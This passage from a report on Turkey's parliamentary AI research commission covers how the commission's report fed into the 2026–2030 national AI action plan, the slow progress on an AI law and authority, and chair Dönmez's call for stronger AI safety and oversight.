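The commission's clearest effect so far has been on the government's own plans. The foreword to *Türkiye Yapay Zekâ Eylem Planı* (2026), the national AI action plan for 2026–2030 published in August, lists the commission's report as one of four documents used to prepare it. The others are the 2021–2025 strategy, the 2024–2025 action plan and a policy paper from a presidential council. The mention shows that officials consulted the report, but not which recommendations they adopted.

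The AI law and the authority had made less visible progress. TMMOB noted that the report's executive summary mentioned two AI laws in preparation. The news site Haberler reported in *TBMM Yapay Zeka Komisyonu Başkanı Dönmez* (2026) that on 15 September 2026 Dönmez was still presenting the authority as a proposal, along with a national AI security strategy.

Commission chair Dönmez was responding to warnings about AI from executives at the companies that build it. In Anadolu Ajansı's *TBMM Yapay Zeka Araştırma Komisyonu Başkanı Dönmez'den "yapay zeka" değerlendirmesi*, he said that safety was no longer a theoretical question, because AI agents could now act with limited human supervision and systems were becoming more involved in critical processes. He rejected stopping AI development and argued that Turkey should build up its security, law, ethics and oversight as fast as the technology advanced.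 He said this had been the report's basic approach.

Dönmez emphasized safety more in his statement than the commission had in its schedule. None of its 13 meetings was specifically about AI agents or keeping advanced systems under control, although the ethics meeting dealt with oversight. He also said Turkey still had to build the legal and governance infrastructure for the age of AI. Parliament had included the legal part of that task in the commission's name nearly two years earlier.
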